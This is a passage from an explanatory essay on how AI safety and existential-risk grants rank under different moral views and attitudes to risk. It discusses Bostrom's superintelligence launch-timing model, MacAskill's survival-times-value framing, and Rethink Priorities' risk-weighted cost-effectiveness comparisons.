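He calls the model very speculative. But a donor who gives it any probability above zero has the same problem, because combining an undefined value with ordinary ones gives an undefined total. Expected value theory then can't rank saving a child above doing nothing, or even rate two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future as equally good.

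His proposed repair compares two options percentile by percentile:

1. Line up each option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Subtract one option's outcome from the other's at each percentile.
3. Leave out an equal sliver at the top and bottom, and average the differences that remain.
4. Shrink the slivers towards nothing and see what the average approaches.

If an act saves a child and changes nothing else, the difference is one life at every percentile, so saving the child ranks higher. The repair also favours reducing extinction risk when the future is more likely to be good than bad. It violates a standard axiom called independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option should never change which of the two is better. Wilkinson accepts this violation because he thinks any rival that satisfies the axiom must give up something equally plausible. He defends trimming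 both ends equally because, he argues, only this method values a symmetrical gamble at its midpoint.

For someone ranking charities, the repair implies that if the long-term future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however small, beats any finite benefit to people alive now. Thorstad's method of removing zeroes has no effect, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. A critic has to reject the model itself, perhaps by arguing that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space. Wilkinson answers that we don't know that endless growth is impossible, but he admits that the true range of possibilities may be too irregular even for his repair.

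### When the size of the future cancels out

Much of this dispute makes no difference to a grantmaker who has already set money aside for existential risk. Suppose two grants cost the same and cut this century's extinction risk by fractions *a* and *b*. They are worth *av* and *bv* under constant risk, and *arv* ÷ *s* and *brv* ÷ *s* in the time of perils, so the ratio of their values is *a* to *b* in both cases.

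An appendix to *High risk, low reward* gives a general version, in which the grant is worth *f* × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) times the value of the whole future, whether later centuries grow or shrink in value. Each grant's value is a multiple of the same future value, so the size of the future can't change their order. Wilkinson's repair also preserves this order, provided the future is more likely to be good than bad. Donors who disagree by twenty orders of magnitude about the number of future people can therefore agree on which of two AI safety grants to fund.

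A comparison with mosquito nets does depend on how long the future is assumed to last, because the nets' main benefits don't grow with its length. The same is true of a comparison with the screening grant in the toy ranking, which prevented a pandemic that civilisation would have recovered from anyway.

The assumed level of future risk can change the ranking even of two projects that both reduce extinction risk, if they work at different times. Suppose one cuts this century's risk by 1 per cent, and the other builds an institution that cuts next century's risk by 10 per cent. If the risk stays at 20 per cent, the first is worth 0.01*v* and the institution 0.08*v*, or eight times as much. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 per cent after this century, the institution is still worth 0.08*v*, but the first project is worth 20*v*, or 250 times as much as the institution. Under constant risk, a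 small cut that lasts for ever is also worth more than one that lasts a century, by a factor of about five if the risk is 20 per cent and about a hundred if it is 1 per cent.

The cancelling also fails when two projects lead to different futures. Suppose one grant removes a microdoom by helping researchers learn to control advanced AI, and the controlled AI then keeps later risk at 0.01 per cent a century. Another removes a microdoom by delaying advanced AI, but leaves humanity facing a 20 per cent risk every century. Humanity can expect to survive for 10,000 centuries in the first future and only five in the second, so the first microdoom is worth 2,000 times as much. Supporters of a delay would answer that it gives researchers time to solve the control problem, in which case both grants may lead to the same safe future. A ranking in microdooms scores the two grants equally whether or not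 they are right.

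## Whose welfare is counted

The length of the future matters only to donors who give future people some weight. On the total view in ethics, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, so adding a happy person makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Extinction is still a catastrophe on that view because it kills 8 billion people, but the people who are never born as a result are not worse off.

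In the toy ranking, this was the choice between *w* = 1 and *w* = 0, and it determined which of two useful grants ranked first. When an intervention changes how soon advanced AI arrives, the same choice can determine whether the intervention counts as beneficial or harmful.

### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent most of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean the deaths of some 60 million people alive today, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, or 7,500 microdooms. For a donor who holds the total view and expects a future of 100 trillion lives, a cut of less than one microdoom would be enough to justify the delay.

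The 0.75-point figure assumes that AI would end most deaths. A donor who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of this should accept a year's delay for a cut in risk of 0.075 percentage points. The comparison also assumes that AI would make old people young and healthy again, since most people who die in a given year are old. If AI only gave them a few more years, their deaths would count for much less against the deaths of everyone.

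### Bostrom's model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this calculation in years of life. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence with the right values would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy still rises as long as

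(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. In the next version of the model people can wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and *k* the rate at which research shrinks the remaining risk. Expected years of life are highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

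**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + *k*)**

With 40 years left before the launch and 1,400 after it, m₀ is 2.5 per cent and m₁ about 0.07 per cent. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, *k* is 0.105 and the best moment is when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. These are the waits for different starting points:

| Starting risk | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
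| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms it.)

The model's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die each year, whatever their age. That means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. With the real rate of about 0.75 per cent, the formula's threshold for launching falls from a risk of 18.6 per cent to 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth a year, the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years. It should be a little shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise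 as they age.

A donor who holds the total view can use nearly the same formula. The drawback of waiting is then mainly the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first, which is about 6.7 per cent a century on Toby Ord's figures. Replacing the death rate with this figure and setting m₁ to zero means waiting until the risk from AI is below 1 per cent, which takes more than 30 years in the same example. Binder (2021) modelled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was nevertheless surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept more risk.

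For a starting risk of 50 per cent that shrinks by a tenth a year, Bostrom finds that discounting later years of life at 3 per cent lengthens the wait before launch from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good shortens it to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it again to 8.4.

Bostrom then lets safety research speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20 per cent. The risk falls by 5 per cent a year until the system arrives, at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months afterwards, and at 25 per cent for the year after that. The best plan would be to build the system without delay and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A donor who accepted this would fund faster AI development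 and efforts to make a short pause possible at the end. But most of the case for hurrying in this scenario comes from the assumption that safety research will speed up so sharply once the system exists.

Bostrom says that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves. He also says a pause could go wrong by coming too early, pushing the work into military programmes, or letting computing power build up so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends.

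### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences, and their consent. He thinks most people would reject the question if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In response to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a patient also decides for himself whether to have surgery, and may still want someone to work out the odds.

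Jan Kulveit made a related point when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. Many living people want their children to flourish and the world not to end, so even a person-affecting view, which counts only living people, gives reason to protect the future. This objection is strong because it doesn't require anyone to give up that view. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimated how much this concern for the future matters. If people would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations, the eight-month wait becomes eleven years, and their life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008.

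Commenters disagree about how much people care about humanity's future. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when the question was put in the plainest terms. Another answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy.

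The reader who rebuilt the model found an uncomfortable implication in a footnote, where Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simple version treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple version shows only when life expectancy rises, and that the other models include some of what it omits. He also said that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is the whole truth, though he thinks it may deserve some weight in a more complex view.

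Critics also asked about other ways to live longer, and Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would make it better to wait. So a donor who cares only about people alive now has a reason to fund longevity research as a form of AI safety, since it makes a delay less harmful to those people. None of the rankings of AI safety work described earlier includes longevity research.

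### Survival times value

Forethought, a research organisation, reaches different priorities by counting future people and then asking how well they will live. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, starts from the product

**value of the future = S × F**

where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best future that is feasible. MacAskill's own estimates are close to 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F, so the future is worth 0.08. One more percentage point of survival makes it 0.81 × 0.10, a gain of 0.001. One more point of value makes it 0.80 × 0.11, a gain of 0.008.

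Removing all the risk to survival would add 0.02, while raising F to 100 per cent would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much as removing all the risk.

The worlds we save may also be worse than average. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F is 10 per cent on average. But if an intervention has prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, and the expected value of F is then only 1.9 per cent. Saving that world was worth about a fifth of what the average suggested. They also mention an opposite possibility, that the danger from AI and the value of a good future could both be higher if computers turn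 out to be capable of far more than we now get from them.

The choice of whose welfare to count also affects S. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. If that civilisation's welfare counts as much as ours, a pandemic that kills only people destroys less of the future than it seems to. An AI that took over and kept any successor from arising would destroy more, so AI safety rises in the ranking relative to pandemic work.

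### Two objections to the eight-to-one ratio

The ratio compares percentage points of S and F, which cost a donor different amounts. It also depends on where the top of the scale is, which MacAskill and Trammell put at the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person thinks possible. If a donor comes to believe that futures ten times better are feasible, F drops from 10 to 1 per cent and the ratio rises from 8 to 80, although no project has become more useful. Each point of F then stands for ten times as much good, so it should be about ten times as hard to gain.

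Setting F low is also a moral judgement. MacAskill suspects that a world without today's obvious evils would still fall far short of the best one. Someone who thinks such a world would be 80 per cent as good as possible, and who expects it to come about if humanity survives, should set F at 80 per cent. A one-point increase in the chance of survival is then worth the same as a one-point increase in F.

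MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection. A company or foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment by itself, but rights for digital minds and rules for settling space need governments to agree. People who fear for their lives may eventually pay for safety, whereas giving AI systems rights might go against their interests. Some of the problems will also arise only once AI is very capable, when it could do most of the work on them. And if superintelligence is less than about three years away, a new field may not have time to achieve anything.

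In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell reply that hardly anyone has tried, and that work against AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago. They put the scale of the problem at about 100 times that of survival and guess that it is 10 to 100 times as neglected. Multiplied together, these estimates favor the work by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before accounting for tractability. Yet they claim only that its priority is at least roughly comparable, while arguing that tractability seldom varies by more than a factor of 100. Either they expect an unusually large penalty for tractability, or they wisely distrust the product of their own estimates.

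### Three grants, three winners

Suppose three grants cost the same. All the numbers are invented.

- **Technical safety:** research that removes 10 microdooms and doesn't change when advanced AI arrives.
- **Pausing:** a campaign that removes 100 microdooms and delays advanced AI by a week on average.
- **Governance:** work against concentration of power that leaves the risk of extinction alone but raises F by a hundredth of a percentage point.

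If AI would end most deaths, delaying it by a week would mean 1.19 million more lives lost. The last two columns use MacAskill's S and F and are measured in millionths of the value of the best feasible future. A week of deaths is too small to show on that scale.

| Grant | People alive now | Future people too, survival only | Future people too, survival times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | +80,000 lives | 1 | **1** |
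| Pausing | −390,000 lives | 10 | 10 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 80 |

A different intervention ranks first in each column. The campaign is harmful if only living people count, but its value rises quickly as AI's medical benefits become less likely. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending most deaths, the delay leads to 119,000 deaths and the campaign saves a net 681,000 lives, far more than the research.

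The zero for governance in the first column is a little too low, since living people would also suffer under a dictatorship and might benefit from work on who gets the new medicine. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would barely rise.

Technical safety is cost-effective in every column, though it ranks first in only one. The work it includes might change for a donor who wants to raise F. MacAskill thinks that, for this goal, advanced AI should have good values and be able to reflect on them, as well as accept correction.

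### Outcomes worse than extinction

All of this assumes that the future is worth having. Bostrom gives positive weight to life after a successful launch, and MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is above zero, because otherwise raising S would do harm. Suffering-focused views, which prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, cast doubt on that assumption.

Suppose that survival has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a good future worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a terrible one worth −10, while extinction is worth 0. If happiness and suffering count equally, survival has an expected value of 8. If suffering counts ten times as much, survival is worth 9 − 10 = −1, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point reduces expected value by 0.01. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the good one adds 1.1. A donor who weighs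 suffering this heavily would therefore rank preventing terrible futures first and work that only prevents extinction last.

Technical safety becomes hard to place in such a ranking. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that near-misses can be worse than failure, because an AI that obeys its owners perfectly could let a few people dominate everyone else forever. Others replied that no one needs servants when machines do everything better, and that most powerful people are selfish rather than cruel. Having no need for servants would remove one motive for oppression but not the wish to dominate, so these replies only partly answer the worry.

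Another commenter, who holds a suffering-focused view, reached the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's about haste, arguing that if civilisation is in bad shape, launching superintelligence is even less attractive. A donor with this view could therefore rank a pause high, as a longtermist could, but for a different reason, and the two would disagree about when to end it.

MacAskill treats risks of astronomical suffering as part of F and says they might be the top priority, depending on one's values. His series concentrates on making good futures better. A scale from 0 to 100 per cent encourages that focus, since the worst futures fall below 0.

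### Animals and digital minds

Counting animals can also make the future's expected value negative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each human life worth +1 comes with 1,000 farmed animals whose lives are as bad as the human life is good. If an animal counts for more than a thousandth of a person, that future has negative total value. Anyone who gives animals that much weight should consider how AI will affect farming before funding work to reduce extinction risk. This could strengthen the case for AI safety if advanced AI makes animal-free meat cheap.

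Digital minds are AI systems that might be conscious. A person-affecting view ought to include any present system that has feelings. But most of the digital minds that could ever live don't exist yet, and people can still decide whether to make them, so that view doesn't count their happiness, however many there might be. The total view includes them all, and they could easily outnumber humans. Bostrom puts their moral status among the "arcane" matters he leaves for later work.

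Counting AI systems would also mean counting any harm that safety research does to them. If a system can suffer, confining it, testing it under pressure and retraining it might harm it, and a grant for such work would need to prevent enough danger to outweigh that harm. Neither the microdoom model nor the QARY model has a term for this harm or for animal welfare.

AI safety funders mostly consider animal welfare separately from their AI grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through its themed rounds, and Coefficient, through its worldview diversification, both set aside money for animals, but neither ranks an AI grant lower because of how it might affect them.

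The effective altruism movement has debated these questions more than its AI rankings reflect. Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic*, recalls week-long debates on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether AI welfare should be a priority and whether to prevent extinction or improve the future. For the next debate, Tremlett proposed asking whether a world in which AI goes well for humans will by default go well for other sentient beings. Ranking interventions by their effects on people alone is justified only if the answer is yes or if animals and AI systems don't matter.

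### Dividing money between moral views

A donor may be unsure which of these views is right. Take one with $100,000 who gives 60 per cent to the person-affecting view and 40 per cent to the total view, and who has to choose among the three grants. Several methods are available:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the likelier view | All to technical safety |
| Let each view spend its share | $60,000 to technical safety, $40,000 to governance |
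| Maximise expected value, counted in lives | All to governance |
| Maximise expected value after scoring each view's worst grant 0 and its best 1 | All to governance |

In the third row, the total view determines the ranking because its numbers are bigger. If the best future holds 100 trillion lives, the governance grant is worth 8 billion lives, and it would come first even if the donor gave the total view a probability of 1 per cent. The ranking therefore follows whichever view assigns the most value, even though the method looks neutral.

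Rescaling prevents that but makes the scores depend on which options are listed, which is another hidden weight. The pausing campaign is so bad on the person-affecting view that governance scores 0.83 by comparison. Governance's total is therefore 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.90, against 0.60 for technical safety. Removing the campaign, which the donor was never going to fund, makes governance the worst option for living people. Governance then scores 0 on that view, so its total falls to 0.40 and the grant goes to technical safety instead.

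The research organisation Rethink Priorities offers a "moral parliament" tool in which imaginary delegates represent the views and the user picks a rule for combining their choices. Two of these rules came up in the discussion under Tremlett's post. The "moral marketplace" gives each delegate a share of the budget, as in the second row of the table. "Maximize minimum" picks the allocation that leaves the least satisfied view as satisfied as possible, however few delegates it has.

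Robi Rahman called the second of these rules nonsensical for a donor. Rahman argued that anyone could direct the whole budget to shrimp by inventing a god who will torture people for eternity unless they give to shrimp, because the donor can't be completely certain that the god doesn't exist. Rahman also doubted that individuals should split their donations, since a donor does more good by giving everything to the better option. The reply was that this argument assumes the donor should maximise expected value across moral views, which is itself in dispute.

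Worldview diversification splits the budget among several views, so no single view determines all the spending. But someone still has to decide which views get a share and how large each share is, and if nobody speaks for animals or digital minds in that decision, they get nothing.

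## Rethink Priorities' comparison under different attitudes to risk

Two donors who agree about whose welfare counts and about every probability can still rank grants differently if one is more averse to risk. Many people would rather save 8,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion, although the expected value is the same. Rethink Priorities' *Is x-risk the most cost-effective if we count only the next few generations?* (2023) examined how far the case for reducing existential risk depends on treating such options as equally good.

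Laura Duffy, who wrote the study, gave equal weight to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and no weight to anyone after that. This period includes her own hypothetical grandchildren and perhaps great-great-grandchildren.

### Twelve ways to spend $100 million

Duffy started from earlier guesses about how much risk money can remove, several of which Eli Lifland had collected in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. A proposed fund would cut existential risk by one basis point for every $100 million to $1 billion, or $125 to $1,250 per life saved. 80,000 Hours had once estimated that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and a starting risk of 10 per cent, which gives $375 per life saved. Per $1 billion, the fund would remove 1 to 10 basis points of risk, and the 80,000 Hours estimate implies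 3.3. Lifland still thought that putting existential risk ahead of causes such as animal welfare probably requires giving future generations some weight.

Duffy built twelve scenarios around figures like these. Each involves a $100 million project that may do nothing, reduce existential risk, or backfire and raise it. If the project backfires, the harm is 10% to 100% as large as the benefit would have been.

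| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion, on average | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 3.5 | 422 |
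| 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 55 | 6,320 |

She calls scenarios 1 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible but not conservative, and 10 to 12 implausible. Others in the field would classify them differently. Sempere's simulation of technical safety research averaged about 136 basis points per $1 billion, nearly twice the figure in scenario 10. The model of AI safety careers, with 3,000 people in the field, gives about 10 basis points, a little above scenario 7.

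Duffy assumed that all twelve projects do more good than harm on average, so the study can't help a donor who suspects that a grant makes things worse on average.

### Nets, hens and shrimp

For comparison, Duffy estimated the healthy years gained per $1,000 from mosquito nets, from campaigns to get hens out of cages, and from two ways of helping farmed shrimp. The animal results depend on each species' welfare range, which is how good or bad its life can be relative to a human life. Rethink Priorities' own estimate for hens averages 0.29, assuming hens are sentient. Duffy also tried values from 0.01 to 0.04.

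| Intervention | Rethink Priorities' animal weights | Low animal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,132 | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |
| Mosquito nets | 19 | 19 |

The inputs are so rough that Duffy treats any two results that differ by less than a factor of ten as a tie. By that standard, a project has to reduce risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to beat nets. Most of the earlier estimates are above that threshold.

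Cage-free campaigns for hens are much harder to beat. On Rethink Priorities' weights, only scenario 11 does more than ten times as much good as these campaigns. A project would need to remove roughly 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion to match them, which is about what the career model gives. On the low weights, 0.6 basis points would be enough. A donor who counts only the next few generations can therefore accept all the AI safety numbers and still fund hen campaigns, depending on the weight given to hens, which is unrelated to AI.

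### Risk-weighted expected utility

All of this is ordinary expected value. To model aversion to risk, Duffy used several theories, the main one being the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let P₂ be the probability of getting x₂ or something better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. Then

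**REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …**

where u is the value of an outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. The person starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to its probability. If r(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives expected value. If r(*p*) = *p*², unlikely improvements count for much less.

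Suppose a donor can save 100 people for sure or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The expected values are 100 and 1,000, so the gamble is ten times better. With *p*² as the weighting, the sure option is still worth 100, but the gamble is worth

(0.000001)² × 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

and the sure option is now 100,000 times better.

Squaring the probabilities makes a donor severely risk-averse. Such a donor needs a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10, whereas one who maximises expected value needs 1 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a companion report by Duffy, finds that even a milder theory, which requires 3 per cent in the same choice, rules out every existential-risk project in the report if donors apply it to the difference their own money makes.

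### What the donor is averse to

That last condition matters more than the amount of aversion. The $1 million research grant in the toy ranking lowers a 10 per cent risk of extinction by one in a million. Spending the same amount on nets would save about 182 people, and we can treat that as certain.

A donor who is averse to bad states of the world considers the whole world's prospects. The grant raises the chance that 8 billion people survive from 0.9 to 0.900001. Squaring both probabilities and taking the difference gives 0.0000018, which multiplied by 8 billion is 14,400 lives. A donor who is averse to making no difference considers only the grant's effect, which has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people and otherwise saves no one.

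| Attitude | Research grant | Nets |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 8,000 lives | 182 |
| Averse to bad states of the world | 14,400 | 182 |
| Averse to making no difference | 0.008 | 182 |

Both risk-averse donors use the same formula, with the same *p*², but their valuations of the grant differ by a factor of 1.8 million because one wants to avoid extinction and the other wants to avoid wasting the money.

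### How the order changed in the study

Duffy modelled both attitudes and a third, under which a donor gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe even if none would have happened. A donor with this third attitude dislikes ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves), so they give extra weight to pessimistic estimates of a project's effect.

The scores below are exponents of ten, so 2 means 100 units per $1,000 and 3 means 1,000 units. A minus sign means the project is worse than doing nothing.

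| Option | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference (low) | Averse to ambiguity about the change in risk (higher) | Averse to bad states (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 10 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Cage-free, Rethink's weights | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Scenario 7 | 2.9 | −1.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 9 | 2.9 | −2.7 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Scenario 5 | 2.3 | −1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
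| Scenario 2 | 1.7 | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0.7 |
| Mosquito nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Scenarios 7 and 9 are nearly tied for a risk-neutral donor. Their scores diverge in the ambiguity column because scenario 7 is likely to work, while scenario 9 usually does nothing and often backfires when it has an effect. This is the most usable result in the study because a grantmaker who can't say how much risk a project removes might still be able to say which of the two scenarios it resembles.

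The column for making no difference is less trustworthy. Scenarios 4, 7 and 10 have the same odds of success and differ only in how much risk they remove, with 7 in the middle, so it makes little sense that only 7 should be harmful. Under another difference-making theory in the study, which weights outcomes by how bad they are, the three score 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1, which is the expected order. Chance is a likely explanation, because averted catastrophes are so rare in simulations like these that a few runs can determine whether a score is positive or negative.

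The last column of Duffy's table also seems at odds with her text. She writes that aversion to bad states makes existential-risk work look better relative to the other causes, as it does in the toy example, but in the table scenario 4 goes from ten times as good as nets to about level with them. Work on hens keeps its place partly because the bad states in her model include immense suffering among hens and shrimp as well as extinction, but that doesn't explain why scenario 4 falls relative to nets.

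Risky projects can still score badly for risk-averse donors when the effects are assumed to last longer. In the companion report, Duffy assumes the effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The riskier of two existential-risk projects then ranks first for a risk-neutral donor, at over 100,000 units per $1,000. For a donor with moderate aversion to making no difference, it scores below −100,000, because a longer future increases the harm from a backfire as well as the benefit from success.

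### Objections to caring about one's own difference

Wanting to be sure of having done some good is a common and decent motive, and it gives donors a reason to spread their money. Suppose two independent projects each have an even chance of working, and each, if it works, would save 100 people with the full budget or 50 with half. Under the *p*² weighting, funding one project is worth 25, while splitting the money is worth 31.25. Buchak's theory therefore supports diversification here, and *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each justify it.

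But people who need help don't care who provides it. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a rescue team saves 100 people (heads) or nobody (tails). A donor can pay for one extra rescue either way, which brings the totals to 101 on heads and 1 on tails. For the same money, she can have the team go out on tails instead and add two rescues either way, which makes the totals 2 and 102. An even chance of 102 or 2 is better than an even chance of 101 or 1, but the second plan makes a difference of −98 on heads and +102 on tails. On the *p*² weighting, that is worth −48, while the first plan is worth +1. She chooses the first plan, though it is worse, because she would feel responsible for the 98 fewer rescues on heads.

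Donors who each avoid risk can also do badly as a group. Imagine 1,000 donors who can each either save one person for sure or take an independent 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Under the *p*² weighting, the gamble is worth 0.1 lives, so they all choose the sure option and save 1,000 people in total. If they had all gambled, they would have saved 10,000 on average, with a 99.95 per cent chance of saving at least 2,000.

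*Better difference-making views* raises the further problem that almost any act might accidentally have terrible side effects. Suppose that acting and not acting each carry a 1 per cent chance of setting off a tornado that kills 100 people, but in different circumstances. These risks cancel out for the people living near the tornado, but not for the donor. An act that saves one life for certain is worth −0.98 once she includes the tornado she might cause and the one she might prevent, so she should not act.

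Duffy found cage-free campaigns good under nearly every attitude to risk she tried, but that result depends partly on which side effects the model includes. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement of a later project argued that changes in land use from such campaigns could affect ants and termites in the soil more than the campaigns help hens, and that nobody knows whether those effects would be good or bad. Enough risk aversion would then favour doing nothing. Rethink Priorities replied that it leaves out such indirect effects because it has no framework for treating them consistently across interventions.

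### From a model to a fund

Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause model alongside these reports in 2023. Users enter a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 samples and simulates what happens in each. In some samples there is no catastrophe to prevent, in others one happens despite the project, and occasionally the project prevents or causes one.

When users allow a long future, the average result for existential-risk work swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities says the average stabilizes only after billions of samples. Nearly all the value comes from rare samples in which humanity lasts a very long time and spreads through space quickly. The model also assumes that its inputs are independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, existential-risk work could be hugely harmful on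 average.

Rethink Priorities (2026) uses the successor to divide donations to its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, among eight other funds, including Longview Philanthropy's fund for AI safety. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from several of the organisations behind the recipient funds.

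The new model scores each fund under 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights and attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the attitude to risk can matter, using data from March 2026. A donor with $10 million cares only about people and gives some weight to the far future. Changing nothing else, the walkthrough compares a risk-neutral donor with one who discounts the top 2.5 per cent of each fund's possible results, down to nothing at the very top:

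| Fund | Risk-neutral | Best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The risk-neutral donor gives everything to biosecurity, while the sceptical donor gives everything to GiveWell. The estimated value of AI safety work changes from hugely positive to negative by an even larger amount.

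A rare disaster can make an average negative even when the most likely outcome is no effect, so the walkthrough is misleading when it attributes the negative scores to the model treating the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. The discount also applies only to the best outcomes, not the worst. Suppose a grant has a 2 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is +1. Discounting the best outcomes removes nearly all of the good and none of the harm, so the grant scores about −1. Wilkinson's method for handling undefined expected values trims the best and worst outcomes equally, and would not have this effect. A donor may have reasons to distrust optimistic estimates more than pessimistic ones, but the negative score for AI safety is not evidence that the grants do harm.

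Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 2.5 per cent threshold is a judgement call and that a different threshold would change the results. The current version of the model also has separate discounts for effects that fade and for effects whose direction is very uncertain.

Predictions about AI affect the split of money less than one might expect. When the fund launched, it cut the value of everything except AI safety by 40 per cent, to allow for the possibility that AI will make other work pointless. A staff member chose the figure after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. When a reader asked whether it was too low, he answered that even a 90 per cent cut would not send much more money to AI safety, because a worldview must first accept bets that are unlikely to succeed. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* similarly rates attitudes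 to risk as at least as important to the final split as the cost-effectiveness estimates.

### Fanaticism

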